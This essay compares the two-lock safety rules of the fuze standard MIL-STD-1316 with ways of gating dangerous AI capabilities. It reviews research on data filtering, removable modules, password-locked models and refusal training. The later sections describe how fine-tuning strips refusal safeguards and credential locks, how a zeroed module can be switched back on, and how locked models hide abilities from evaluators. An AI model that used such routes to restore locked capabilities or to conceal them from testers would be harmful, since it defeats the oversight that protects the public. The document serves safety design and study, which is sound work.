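# Fuze arming safety under MIL-STD-1316 and the gating of dangerous AI capabilities

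## Fuzes, the safety standard and the argument from them to AI

A fuze is the part of a munition that keeps it safe until launch and sets it off at the intended place or time. Bombs, missiles, rockets and most artillery shells have one. *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994), the US military's fuze handbook, divides a fuze's work into safety, arming and firing. Safety covers storage, transport, rough handling and launch. In arming, the fuze senses the physical conditions of actual use, including travel to a safe distance, and makes the munition ready to explode. Finally, in firing, it detects the right point in space or time and sets off the charge.

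The US military standard MIL-STD-1316 sets design rules for the safety and arming of fuzes. At least two independent safety features must keep the munition from arming, each released by a different physical condition, and the munition must not arm until it is far enough from the people who launched it. Some AI models have abilities that could do serious harm, and developers could similarly lock such an ability until several separate conditions hold. Whether the record of fuzes is a reason to trust this design for AI depends on why it works in fuzes.

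### The explosive train

The main charge of a munition is a fairly insensitive explosive. This makes it safer to store and carry, but it also means that a small spark or blow will not set it off. A fuze therefore starts with a small detonator made of a much more sensitive explosive. The detonator sets off a less sensitive charge, which strengthens the detonation enough to set off the main charge. This chain of explosive elements, from the detonator to the main charge, is called the explosive train.

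The detonator is the dangerous part of a fuze to store and handle. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, a summary of thirty years of practice at the US Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, gives two reasons. The common type of detonator fires on very little energy, and most surroundings contain that much. Its explosive also reacts to shock and heat, even without a firing signal. Designers therefore put a barrier between the detonator and the rest of the explosive train. If the detonator goes off by accident in a storeroom, the barrier stops the detonation wave and the main charge does not explode. Engineers call this an interrupted explosive train.

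Some newer fuzes have no barrier. Every explosive in their train is insensitive, and only a specific and unusual electrical pulse can set off the first one, so designers instead use switches to keep energy away from the firing circuit until the munition has met the conditions for arming. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* (1998), the fifth revision of the standard, describes this move from mechanical to electronic control. Electronic fuzes more closely resemble AI safeguards, since sensors, logic and switches do what a moving piece of metal does in older fuzes. They also worried Fowler more. He warns that as designs grow more complex, designers are more likely to overlook whether their safety features are truly independent.

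The safety and arming device is the part of a fuze that prevents arming until the munition has met the required conditions. It contains the safety features, each of which is an element or combination of elements that prevents unintended arming or functioning. Fowler counts the switch in an electronic fuze, together with the sensors and logic that control it, as a single safety feature, because an error in any of these can allow unintended arming.

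A fuze is armed when any firing stimulus, intended or not, can make it function. The standard also gives a numerical test for this. Arming is thus a different event from exploding, and Fowler counts a fuze that arms when it should not as a safety failure even if nothing goes off.

### From storage to the armed state

A missile fired from a warship may have a barrier in its explosive train and two locks on that barrier. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a briefing by the Army office that manages fuzes, divides the life of such a weapon into five stages: a long period of manufacture, shipping and storage; the preparations for launch; the launch; the arming delay; and the armed flight to the target.

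The missile may spend years in storage, where heat, vibration, static electricity or clumsy handling might fire the detonator. During that time, both locks hold the barrier closed. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires at least two independent safety features to lock the barrier mechanically, and none may be removed before the launch cycle begins, when the launch becomes irreversible. The locks open only in response to an environmental stimulus, a physical signal from the conditions the fuze is in. Fowler advises designers to choose stimuli that occur nowhere else in the weapon's service life, so that no truck ride or fall from a crane resembles a launch.

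Before firing, the crew powers the missile and enters its settings. Electricity now reaches parts that had no power in storage, so a stray voltage could cause trouble. The barrier and its locks have not moved. Revision E also forbids any design that would arm early if its electrical safety features failed before, during or after power-up.

When the motor ignites, the missile accelerates harder and for longer than anything before launch could make it, and this opens the first lock. Gun shells use the same effect, which gunners call setback. As the shell accelerates forward, inertia pushes the loose parts of its fuze to the rear. The second lock responds to a different physical condition, such as a change in air pressure or the motion of leaving the launcher. A violent knock on deck might conceivably open the first lock, but it would not produce the second condition, so the barrier would stay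 shut.

When both locks have opened, the missile is still close to the ship, and an explosion would kill the people who fired it. The arming delay, which is the time or distance between launch and arming, must therefore last until the missile has passed the safe separation distance, beyond which an explosion poses an acceptable hazard to the launcher and its crew. Fowler describes devices that also use launch acceleration to verify this distance, because the acceleration is strong enough and lasts long enough for them to do so before they commit to arming.

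When the delay ends, the barrier moves out of the way and the missile is armed. If a stray signal then fires the detonator, the warhead explodes. The safety features no longer prevent this, so the crew is protected only by its distance from the missile.

According to Fowler, one Navy family of safety and arming devices based on launch acceleration began with a device for the Terrier missile in 1957, and more than 175,000 units had entered service without a safety failure. That record is too small to prove a failure rate of one in a million by itself, but it is good evidence that the general design works.

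### History of the standard

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, according to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a talk from the Army's fuze division. They were also typically "inline", with nothing between the sensitive element and the rest of the explosive train, and warheads were prone to going off accidentally. The requirement for two independent arming environments began with Second World War fuzes. According to the talk, most safety requirements were adopted after soldiers and civilians had been killed.

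The written standard came later. The Army talk dates the base document to before 1967 and Revision A to about 1969, but a government catalogue is better evidence and gives more exact dates. It dates Revision A, the Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1970), to 17 September 1970 and lists the two documents that revision replaced: the Navy's original MIL-STD-1316, of 16 June 1967, and a separate standard, MIL-STD-332, of May 1969.

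The Navy's reasons for writing the standard are less certain. A talk at the 55th annual fuze conference of the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, traces it to a safety programme that followed accidents on carrier flight decks. In one accident it describes, heat set off a rocket warhead beneath an aircraft, more warheads exploded within a minute, and the fire killed 28 people and destroyed 15 aircraft. Those details match the fire on USS Enterprise in January 1969. That fire cannot have prompted the first version, which was issued a year and a half earlier, but it may well have influenced Revision A. The U.S. Naval Ordnance Laboratory's *The Navy's Plans for Design Safety of Fuzes* (1967), dated three and a half weeks after the original standard, describes a fuze safety design programme already developing from an ad hoc group's recommendations. The laboratory modelled the programme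 on the reliability engineering methods of the time. The standard therefore seems to have come partly from planned engineering work, which the carrier fires later made more urgent.

Later revisions mostly followed changes in technology. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) dates the first guidelines for electronic safety and arming to Revision D, in 1991. Revision E followed in July 1998 and Revision F on 18 August 2017. Janow, then head of the Army Fuze Management Office, was describing a draft of Revision F five years before publication, but the foreword to the published version, the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), confirms several of his points. The foreword lists a new definition of common-cause failure (the failure of two or more components from one cause), a new paragraph on logic devices, new joint test procedures, and significant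 changes to the control of explosive trains that have no barrier.

Janow expected a new edition of the equivalent NATO standard, STANAG 4187, to eventually replace Revision F, but this has not happened. NATO issued the current version of STANAG 4187 in June 2022, yet the United States has kept its own standard. A one-page notice, the US Military's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2023), validated Revision F on 27 February 2023. Ostar-Exel and Picinic reported in August 2026 that work on Revision G had started, so Revision F is still in force. They list hypersonic weapons, complex logic devices, unmanned systems and artificial intelligence among the pressures on fuze standards. Their concern about AI is with its use in munitions and is unrelated to using fuze rules to control AI.

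### Scope and core requirements

MIL-STD-1316 applies to fuzes and the safety and arming devices within them. Fowler points out that its rules do not normally cover the part of a fuze that detects the target, and that the standard does not address reliability. It sets broad requirements, such as a maximum failure rate, and detailed ones in the areas most critical to safety, such as the choice of explosives, but it does not prescribe a design.

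*MIL-STD-1316E* excludes five groups of items:

- nuclear weapon systems and their trainers
- hand grenades
- flares and signals that people fire from hand-held devices
- manually emplaced ordnance, such as charges that a soldier sets in place
- pyrotechnic countermeasure devices, which aircraft release as decoys

The exclusions matter for any comparison with AI. A soldier who sets a charge by hand produces no launch acceleration for a fuze to sense, and hand-emplaced ordnance has its own standard, MIL-STD-1911. The record of launched munitions therefore comes from weapons whose launch is violent and recognisable.

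The core requirements below follow the wording of Revision E in substance. The contents list of Revision F has the same main subjects, under partly different headings.

A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming on its own. *MIL-STD-1316E* treats features as independent only if the integrity of each is unaffected by whether the others work or fail. The stimuli that release at least two of the features must come from different environments, and designers must avoid environments and stimulus strengths that the fuze may encounter before launch. At least one feature must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move. A crew action can count as an environment only if its signal irreversibly commits the munition to launch, so pressing a button would not qualify if someone could still cancel the launch.

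One of the safety features must delay arming until the munition has reached the safe separation distance, under every operational condition the designers have defined. It must be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

The remaining rules concern failures. A single-point failure occurs when the failure of one element makes the whole safety system fail. Revision E permits none before or at the start of arming. During arming, designers must minimize such weaknesses and confine them to a short window at or near the end of the arming delay, when the munition has almost reached a safe distance. The safety system must also not be vulnerable to shared failures, in which one event disables several features. *MIL-STD-1316E* sets maximum failure rates, the strictest of which is one in a million fuzes before arming begins.

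A designer could satisfy some of these rules and still produce a dangerous fuze. If the same jolt opens both locks, the second adds little protection. Two good locks without an arming delay would protect the armourer in the magazine, but the fuze could still set off the shell close enough to the gun to kill its crew.

### From fuzes to AI capabilities

Capability gating means keeping a dangerous AI capability unusable until stated conditions are met. Suppose a company has a model that can find exploitable flaws in computer networks, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. The company keeps the ability switched off for ordinary customers. It switches it on for one customer, for one job, after ownership records show that the customer owns the network and a member of the company's staff has approved the work. Each of these two checks is a gate, a mechanism that withholds the capability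 until one condition is met. The capability should stay off if either gate stays closed, just as a fuze with two locks should stay unarmed if either lock stays in place.

The argument extends to AI by analogy. Fuzes are dangerous devices that people handle every day, and requiring several independent conditions before they arm has made them very safe. Many people also handle AI models with dangerous capabilities every day, so requiring several independent conditions before such a capability becomes usable should make it safe as well.

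Put like that, the argument leaves out everything that makes the fuze work. Nobody seems to have published a full version, so the premises below are a reconstruction. Each one takes something that must be true of a munition for the rules of MIL-STD-1316 to protect anyone and restates it for AI.

1. The capability has a definable unarmed state.
2. The gates read their conditions from facts and not from claims.
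3. The gates fail independently of one another.
4. Someone can put an upper bound on how often all the gates fail together.
5. There is a point after which use of the capability is safe for the people whom the gates protect.
6. Failing closed is tolerable: when a gate breaks and withholds the capability, people can bear the loss.
7. Nobody is working to satisfy the conditions falsely.

If all seven premises hold for an AI capability, the case for fuze-style gating is strong. But the premises differ in importance and in how they fail.

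Gating requires an unarmed state. An inspector can establish that a fuze is safe by confirming that the barrier is in place or that the firing circuit has too little energy to fire. It is harder to identify what an inspector would check in an AI model. A model that has learned to break into networks but declines to do so still has the ability, and it is debatable whether this is more like a fuze with its barrier in place or an armed fuze that no one has fired.

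The premise about facts and claims comes from the choice of arming stimuli. Launch acceleration is very nearly the launch itself, so a fuze that responds to it is responding to the event that matters. Fowler warns designers against signals that only represent an event, such as a voltage that stands for the commitment to launch, because the fuze might be exposed to the same voltage at any time in its life. A customer's typed statement that she is testing her own network is a similar signal. The ownership record in the example is better, but a person still made it, and it can be out of date or wrong.

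The Army talk advises anyone who wants a safer system to "require more things to go wrong in parallel", because the chance of two separate faults occurring together is the product of their individual chances. Fowler adds that this calculation requires independence, so designers may not multiply the failure rates of safety features that affect one another at all. Two AI gates can look separate and still share a weakness. A safeguard classifier is a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Two classifiers that learned from the same examples may well miss the same request.

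A bound also needs someone who can check it. The US services have review boards for fuzes, and according to the Army talk, each board needs intimate knowledge of how the fuze works. Few people could claim to know a large neural network that well. But losing the bound would weaken the argument less than losing independence would. Several gates that fail separately are better than one, even when nobody can say how much better, while gates that fail together look like extra protection but add little.

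The two cases look least alike on the premise about a point of safety. A fuze protects the launcher and its crew, and it can stop protecting them once the missile has flown clear. It does not protect people at the target, because the weapon is meant to harm them. Most proposals for gating an AI capability aim to protect the public, who do not get further away as the capability is used. In the example, the company wants to protect the owners of other networks, who are in as much danger an hour after the gates open as they were at the start. An AI developer would need something other than distance to serve as safe separation, such as a limit on what the model can reach.

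It is easier to accept, at least in part, that failing closed is tolerable. Fowler observes that making a safety and arming device safer does not normally make it more reliable, and the services accept some loss of reliability because a missile that fails to explode usually does less harm than one that explodes on deck. A company that wrongly refuses a customer also usually loses little. Wrongful refusals would do more harm if defenders came to depend on the capability during an attack.

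The remaining assumption is that nobody is trying to satisfy the conditions falsely. Fowler lists heat, shock, light, static electricity and other sources of energy as hazards for explosives. They may be severe, and in combat they will be, but none is a deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards. A designer can study how often rough handling resembles a launch, choose a stimulus that it almost never resembles, and expect that rate to be the same next year. Revision F does mention counterfeit electronics and cybersecurity, which are threats from people, but its foreword describes that material as advisory. For an AI capability worth stealing, threats from people are the main concern. Some people will try to pass the gates precisely because the capability is dangerous, and they can try again after each refusal. Engineers could not predict how often such people succeed from a failure rate measured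 among honest users.

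## The armed state, and when an AI capability counts as unarmed

MIL-STD-1316 defines arming by what a fuze could do, so an accidental arming is a safety failure even if nothing explodes. The definition is useful only if engineers can tell whether a fuze is armed, and the standard gives them a measurement for this.

A barrier may move aside gradually, and a half-open barrier may stop some detonations but not others. *MIL-STD-1316E* counts the fuze as armed once the barrier's position lets 0.5 percent or more of detonations through, at a confidence level of 95 percent. The confidence level is needed because engineers estimate the rate from a limited number of trials. If they repeated one test, they would need about 600 trials in a row with no detonation getting through to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.5 percent.

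The 0.5 percent threshold is strict. A fuze that let through one detonation in a hundred would count as armed, even though it would be almost useless as a weapon. In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, a set of questions from the Army's fuze office, Lalbahadur (2018) asks engineers whether "armed" means the same in safety work as in reliability work. The next slide gives the Revision F definition, which keeps the 0.5 percent threshold.

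A fuze with no barrier needs a different test, because only a lack of energy keeps it safe. The standard counts it as armed when the available energy reaches the most that the first explosive can receive without firing. No explosive has a sharp limit, so engineers define the limit by a probability of firing. Janow's draft of Revision F used 0.5 percent, again at 95 percent confidence, while Fowler's figure was one in a million. The draft called fuzes between unarmed and armed "partially armed".

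A fuze that relies on a barrier still protects people after its detonator goes off, but one that relies on withholding energy protects them only until the energy arrives, because nothing then stands between the first explosive and the main charge. Fowler's rule is that if common conditions can easily fire the first explosive, a physical barrier must separate it from the rest.

### The definition applied to AI

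By the same reasoning, an AI capability is armed when someone with access could elicit it (get the model to use it) with some request, even if nobody has made that request yet. A capability that the developer believes is locked, but that a customer could elicit, is a safety failure even if no customer ever tries.

Whether a capability is armed also depends on the kind of access a person has. Some customers can only type requests, others can train the model further, and anyone with a copy of it can do whatever they like with it. A capability may be unarmed for the first group and armed for the other two.

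A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. It is a severe test of a lock because it changes the parameters themselves.

Developers have four main ways to keep a capability unarmed. They can keep the model from learning the relevant knowledge, confine the knowledge to parts of the model they can remove, hide it behind a credential, or train the model to refuse. Each method leaves more of the dangerous knowledge in place than the one before.

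### Knowledge the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and searched the training data for them. More than 90 percent of the training documents passed this search and needed no further review. The team ran a small classifier on the rest and removed those it identified as covering the unwanted topics. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, a little over 8 percent of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

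The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on the filtered data. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions that required assessing each possible answer separately, and they did no measurably worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers next fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing topics, over 10,000 parameter updates. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

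Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model took 7,000 times as much training computation as an ordinary model to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents raised the computation only about 30-fold. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little knowledge of biology.

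Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning. With both methods, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the knowledge, although resistance fell more slowly with size in the filtered models. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments, so it is uncertain how long they would resist fine-tuning.

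Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had not learned the biology, still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that online search tools can likewise supply what a developer left out of the training data.

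A filtered model is also hard to gate, because it has no armed state for an approved customer to reach. It is more like a shell with no explosive than a fuze with a barrier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users. Otherwise the company has to train a second model on the full data, and another for every other combination of capabilities it wants to offer.

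### Knowledge in removable parts

Researchers have looked for a way to get several such models from one training run. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how much to change each parameter and in which direction. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to block some of these changes depending on the example, so that developers can choose which part of the network stores a given kind of knowledge and then delete that part.

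In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of each layer's parameters for biology. During training on articles labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change. For a sample of other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the model on the remaining articles in the ordinary way. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

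The researchers then fine-tuned the model until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, while an unlearned model needed only 50. The method required about 5 percent more computation.

It also worked better despite labelling mistakes. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model learned only as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. The reserved parts seem to have absorbed most of the unlabelled text once they had begun to specialise in Spanish. With a data filter, the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

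Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Training on virology always updated the virology module but updated the main network only half the time. An operator switches on only the modules that a customer may use, so a single training run provides sixteen possible combinations.

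With 800 million parameters, this modular model performed about as well as five separate filtered models that together took five times as much computation to train. The researchers scored what remained of a removed subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same skill at predicting text, so complete ignorance scores 0 and an ordinary model scores 1. When they labelled only half the training data, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

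A score of 0.60 still reflects considerable ability in the removed subject. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models do fairly well on any subject because of their general language ability. In their tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a subject reduced performance on it more in larger models. When they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from the removed subjects, the modular models recovered less than an unlearned model did. They expect that a larger sample would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

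Of the four methods, removable modules come closest to a barrier, because the knowledge exists and an operator can connect it or leave it out. The comparison holds only if the module is absent from the machine that runs the model. Roland and colleagues could fully restore a capability by raising its module's contribution from zero to one. A company that keeps the module on the same machine with its contribution set to zero therefore has a switch rather than a barrier, and anyone who gained control of the machine could turn the capability back on.

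### Knowledge behind a credential

A credential lock leaves the knowledge in the model and makes its use depend on a secret. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to train one. A weak model and a strong model answer the same problems. Researchers fine-tune a model to give the strong model's answers when the password is present and the weak model's answers otherwise. Most of the weak examples contain a wrong password, so the model learns to respond only to the correct one.

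The researchers in that study used locks to create a hidden ability they could look for. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the lock in *SudoLM* for actual use. They argued that blocking knowledge for everyone makes a model less useful to qualified experts, so they trained models to release restricted knowledge to users with an assigned key. In two test applications, the key controlled access to that knowledge and the models stayed useful for other work.

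Such locks do not survive further training well. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that in all of them the credential is only part of the model's input text, so someone who can fine-tune the model can bring out the locked behaviour without knowing the key. The paper proposes building access levels into the arrangement of the parameters instead. *Locket* (2025) describes a lock with no secret, so users have nothing to steal or pass on. It resisted adversarial prompts better than password locking did, but that is not evidence that it would resist fine-tuning.

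In fuze terms, a credential lock is like a switch on an explosive train that has no barrier. The model already contains all the knowledge the capability requires, so the password does not supply a missing part.

### Knowledge the model refuses to use

Most users of commercial AI models have encountered the last method. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on sample requests and suitable replies, including refusals, which teaches it to recognise and decline dangerous requests. Some companies also add safeguard classifiers.

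This training hardly changes the model's knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the view that it often works as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and found that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a stronger method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. They fine-tuned a protected model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous topics, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work. The filtered models were unaffected, but the circuit-breaking protection quickly stopped working without any attack, like a fuze that arms while being transported by truck.

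Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, in that it kept models from answering even when the question came with a passage containing the answer. The two methods therefore compensated for some of each other's weaknesses, but no combination held up against both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

A model that refuses dangerous requests also resembles a fuze with no barrier. Designers can omit the barrier because only a rare electrical pulse can fire the first explosive. But a language model responds to ordinary sentences, its most common input, so refusal alone would not be enough if Fowler's rule applied to AI.

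### How to show that a model is unarmed

Fuze designers must also guard against someone mistaking an armed fuze for a safe one. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires at least one feature that assures that the fuze is not armed, such as a design that prevents it from being assembled in an armed state. Revision F modified this guidance and added a visual indicator for bomb fuzes that store energy internally.

AI developers have no such indicator. They usually test a model by asking it to do the dangerous task, or a harmless one like it, and seeing whether it fails. It may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers asked in the wrong way or set a poor test. A password-locked model, for example, gives weak answers without the password, and those answers do not reveal its strong ability.

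The tests can mislead in either direction. O'Brien and colleagues found that a standard multiple-choice test of risky biology was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, where random guessing would score 25. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Even so, one kind of attack on the filtered models succeeded on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to guess better without recovering any biology.

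In Rathi and Radford's comparison, the unlearned model at first appeared to have much less medical knowledge than the filtered models, but it regained that knowledge fastest. Roland and colleagues had a similar result with another unlearning method. Their model did badly on the removed subjects, but a little fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. A developer who tested either model only by asking it questions would have judged it safe.

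A better test is to train the model on the missing subject and measure how much training it needs to catch up. A model that recovers after a few examples probably had the ability all along, while one that needs millions of tokens is probably learning the subject for the first time. Somewhat like the fuze engineer's measurement, the amount of training needed shows how far the model is from being armed.

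The result still depends on how well the testers train the model. *DETER* (2026), which tries to make filtered models even harder to fine-tune, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning can greatly reduce the resistance earlier studies reported. The published figures are therefore best read as the most resistance anyone has shown so far, and a more skilful tester may find less.

When safety is uncertain, Fowler advises designers to choose the safest practical option over a convenient one that they cannot prove safe. A developer who followed this advice would treat a capability as armed until a serious attempt to elicit it had failed. That attempt would include fine-tuning if users could also fine-tune the model. This rule would be burdensome and would lead developers to restrict some harmless models. But under the opposite rule, a capability could count as unarmed just because nobody had tested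 for it.

### Skills with both harmless and harmful uses

The boundaries between subjects are blurry. Rathi and Radford note that whether the word "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security depends entirely on context. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer who wants to catch nearly all hazardous documents therefore has to discard a good deal of useful science.

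An unarmed state is still possible. A barrier interrupts the explosive train at one point and leaves the main charge in place. Similarly, a model can be unarmed and keep its general ability to read, reason and plan if the harmful task also needs specialised knowledge that the developer can remove. This may be true of biological weapons, at least for knowledge that is hard to look up.

Removing a model's cybersecurity module probably does not disarm its ability to find flaws in software. Roland and colleagues trained such a module on research papers, and removing it made the model worse at predicting text of that kind, which is weak evidence about whether a model could attack a network. Someone who reads code closely enough to repair it can often see how to exploit it, and a model with the same skill would not need the papers. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate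 a dangerous capability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

The company in the earlier example, which sells help with network security, probably cannot make its model unarmed without making it bad at programming. It can still control who uses the model and check each request, but in fuze terms the weapon is already armed, and these controls only restrict access to it.

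## Arming conditions sensed from the environment

A fuze can respond only to what it can sense, so its safety depends heavily on which physical conditions the designers choose as signs of a launch. The second premise of the AI argument, that gates respond to facts and not claims, depends on this choice. In the terms of *MIL-STD-1316E*, acceleration is an environment, and a push of a certain strength and duration is a stimulus taken from it. In *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices*, a guide written at the Navy's China Lake laboratory, Sauerlaender (2001) reports that fuze engineers regard the choice of arming conditions as the largest contribution to a device's safety. He advises designers to make this choice before they design the device.

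### Which conditions qualify

The Army strictly applies the rule that two of the stimuli must come from different environments. In *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, a 2011 talk on how the Army approves fuzes, Janow does not count velocity and acceleration as different, presumably because a munition gains velocity by accelerating. The board also would not normally accept two locks that both respond to setback. It makes an exception for multistage rockets and missiles, where each stage has its own pattern of acceleration and the fuze also checks the time between them.

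The rule against conditions that the fuze may meet before launch is harder to follow. Vibration is easy to sense and accompanies most launches, but it also occurs when the weapon is carried by truck. Sauerlaender concedes that very few usable environments are unique to launch. Designers therefore often have to distinguish launch by strength and duration, and he wants a wide gap between the stimulus that arms the fuze and anything similar in the rest of the weapon's life. He asks them to list every circumstance, however unusual, in which the chosen condition might occur, with its strength, duration and probability. Such lists are hard to complete because some circumstances are difficult to foresee. He mentions a fibre-optic tripwire that lasted only until dusk because rabbits liked the taste of its coating.

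One stimulus must come after the munition first moves because the launch can still fail before then. If the motor does not ignite, the missile stays on its launcher beside the crew, with its power on and its settings entered. Movement is therefore better evidence that the missile is leaving than a launch command, which shows only that somebody meant to fire it.

Army reviewers also prefer environments to events inside the munition. Janow's examples of such events include the launcher cable disconnecting, the control surfaces unfolding, and the guidance system signaling that it is working properly. Each normally accompanies a launch, but a fault in the munition could also cause it. The board may accept an event if a second environment is very hard to sense, but it then wants further logic, such as a time window in which the event must occur. The draft of Revision F that Janow described a year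 later allowed a fuze to arm only through a sequence of actions that began with sensing the environment during and after launch.

Some weapons offer much better conditions for arming than others. Fowler notes that bomb fuzes tend to be more complex than missile fuzes because a falling bomb meets few conditions unique to its release. A device that arms on strong acceleration would not work in a munition that never accelerates at more than 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. Small armed drones probably pose a similar problem, since they can take off gently and may come back. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new guidance for fuzes on remotely controlled weapons, which must be recoverable as well as safe.

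### Launch acceleration

Fowler calls launch acceleration an almost ideal arming condition for a mechanical device, provided nothing else the weapon undergoes resembles it. A dropped missile may experience a greater force than a launched one, but only for a moment. A truck may shake a missile for hours, but much less violently. A rocket motor produces acceleration that is both strong and sustained, and a device can require both properties before it arms.

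Acceleration also acts on every part of the missile, including a weight sealed inside the safety and arming device. The device can therefore sense the launch without a cable from outside, which might carry a false signal. Fowler wants safety features and sensors inside the device for this reason, and because engineers then have less equipment to test to strict fuze safety standards.

The weight can move the lock directly. Sauerlaender compares this with an electrical design, in which a sensor turns the push into a voltage that travels by wire to an amplifier and then to a processor. The processor checks the signal and sends it through another amplifier to a motor or small charge, which moves the lock. He counts eight steps in the electrical design and one in the mechanical device. Every step adds parts that can fail, and a stray signal from elsewhere in the weapon might enter the circuit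 and release the lock.

Acceleration alone does not meet all of Fowler's principles. He also recommends that the fuze accept its stimuli only in a set order and within a short time. Suppose a fuze must sense acceleration and then, within two seconds, the pressure of air rushing past. If each stimulus occurs falsely once in twenty years of storage, at unrelated times, the chance that the false pressure signal arrives in the two seconds after the false acceleration is about three in a billion. The window protects far less against a single accident that causes both stimuli in the right order, so the stimuli must also come from different environments.

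Fowler's evidence is the record of the Mark Series, the Navy family of devices that began with the Terrier missile, and he considered launch acceleration central to that record. By the Navy's own count, more than 175,000 devices had gone without a safety failure as of May 1999. The count covers units in service but does not include how many of them were ever in a serious accident. The devices also had other good features, so the record is stronger evidence for the whole design than for any one principle.

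### Energy from the launch

A fuze needs energy to move its barrier or charge its firing circuit. If a battery, a charged capacitor or a bottle of compressed gas already holds that energy, an accident that releases it can arm the fuze. Revision E therefore forbids stored energy for arming wherever designers can practically get the energy from the launch. A missile in a magazine then lacks the energy to arm its fuze, even if the fuze's logic fails.

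In the Mark Series, the acceleration that indicates launch also moves the barrier. Fowler describes another missile fuze in which air pressure from the airflow in flight compresses a spring, which then drives the barrier into the armed position. On the ground there is no such airflow, so the spring stays relaxed.

Some weapons cannot meet this ideal. Certain gun shells must burst at an exact point in the air and may pass over friendly troops first, so the fuze should arm only at the last moment, long after the violent part of the launch is over. Janow reports that the Army board accepted a stored-energy device for the final arming step in such shells, because a lock that opens at launch would hold the barrier if the device fired before then. The manufacturer also had to test the remaining safeguard with that lock missing. The draft of Revision F kept the preference for launch energy. According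 to Janow, designers who used stored energy would have to show that no failure of its source could make the fuze exceed its permitted failure rates.

### Signals that the weapon can produce by itself

Fowler warns against arming conditions that result from something inside the weapon. His example is a thermal battery, which stays inactive until heat starts it. Thermal batteries sometimes start by accident, so a fuze that treats battery power as a sign of launch could receive its arming condition in a missile that nobody had fired. A designer might still make this choice because the battery normally starts only at launch. Fowler prefers acceleration, air pressure or the physical motion of launch, since a faulty part inside the missile cannot easily produce them.

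This problem is more serious when a guidance computer reports the launch to the fuze. The computer already tracks the missile's flight, so this design needs fewer sensors. In the version Fowler describes, the computer sends two signals, one for each environment. The fuze appears to have the two conditions the standard requires, but both come from one computer. If the computer goes out of control, it may send both signals while the missile is still in its rack, and they would be identical to the signals of a real launch. The computer would therefore need a safety failure rate of no more than one in a million. Fowler considers that too expensive in most cases and says the approach has proved impractical.

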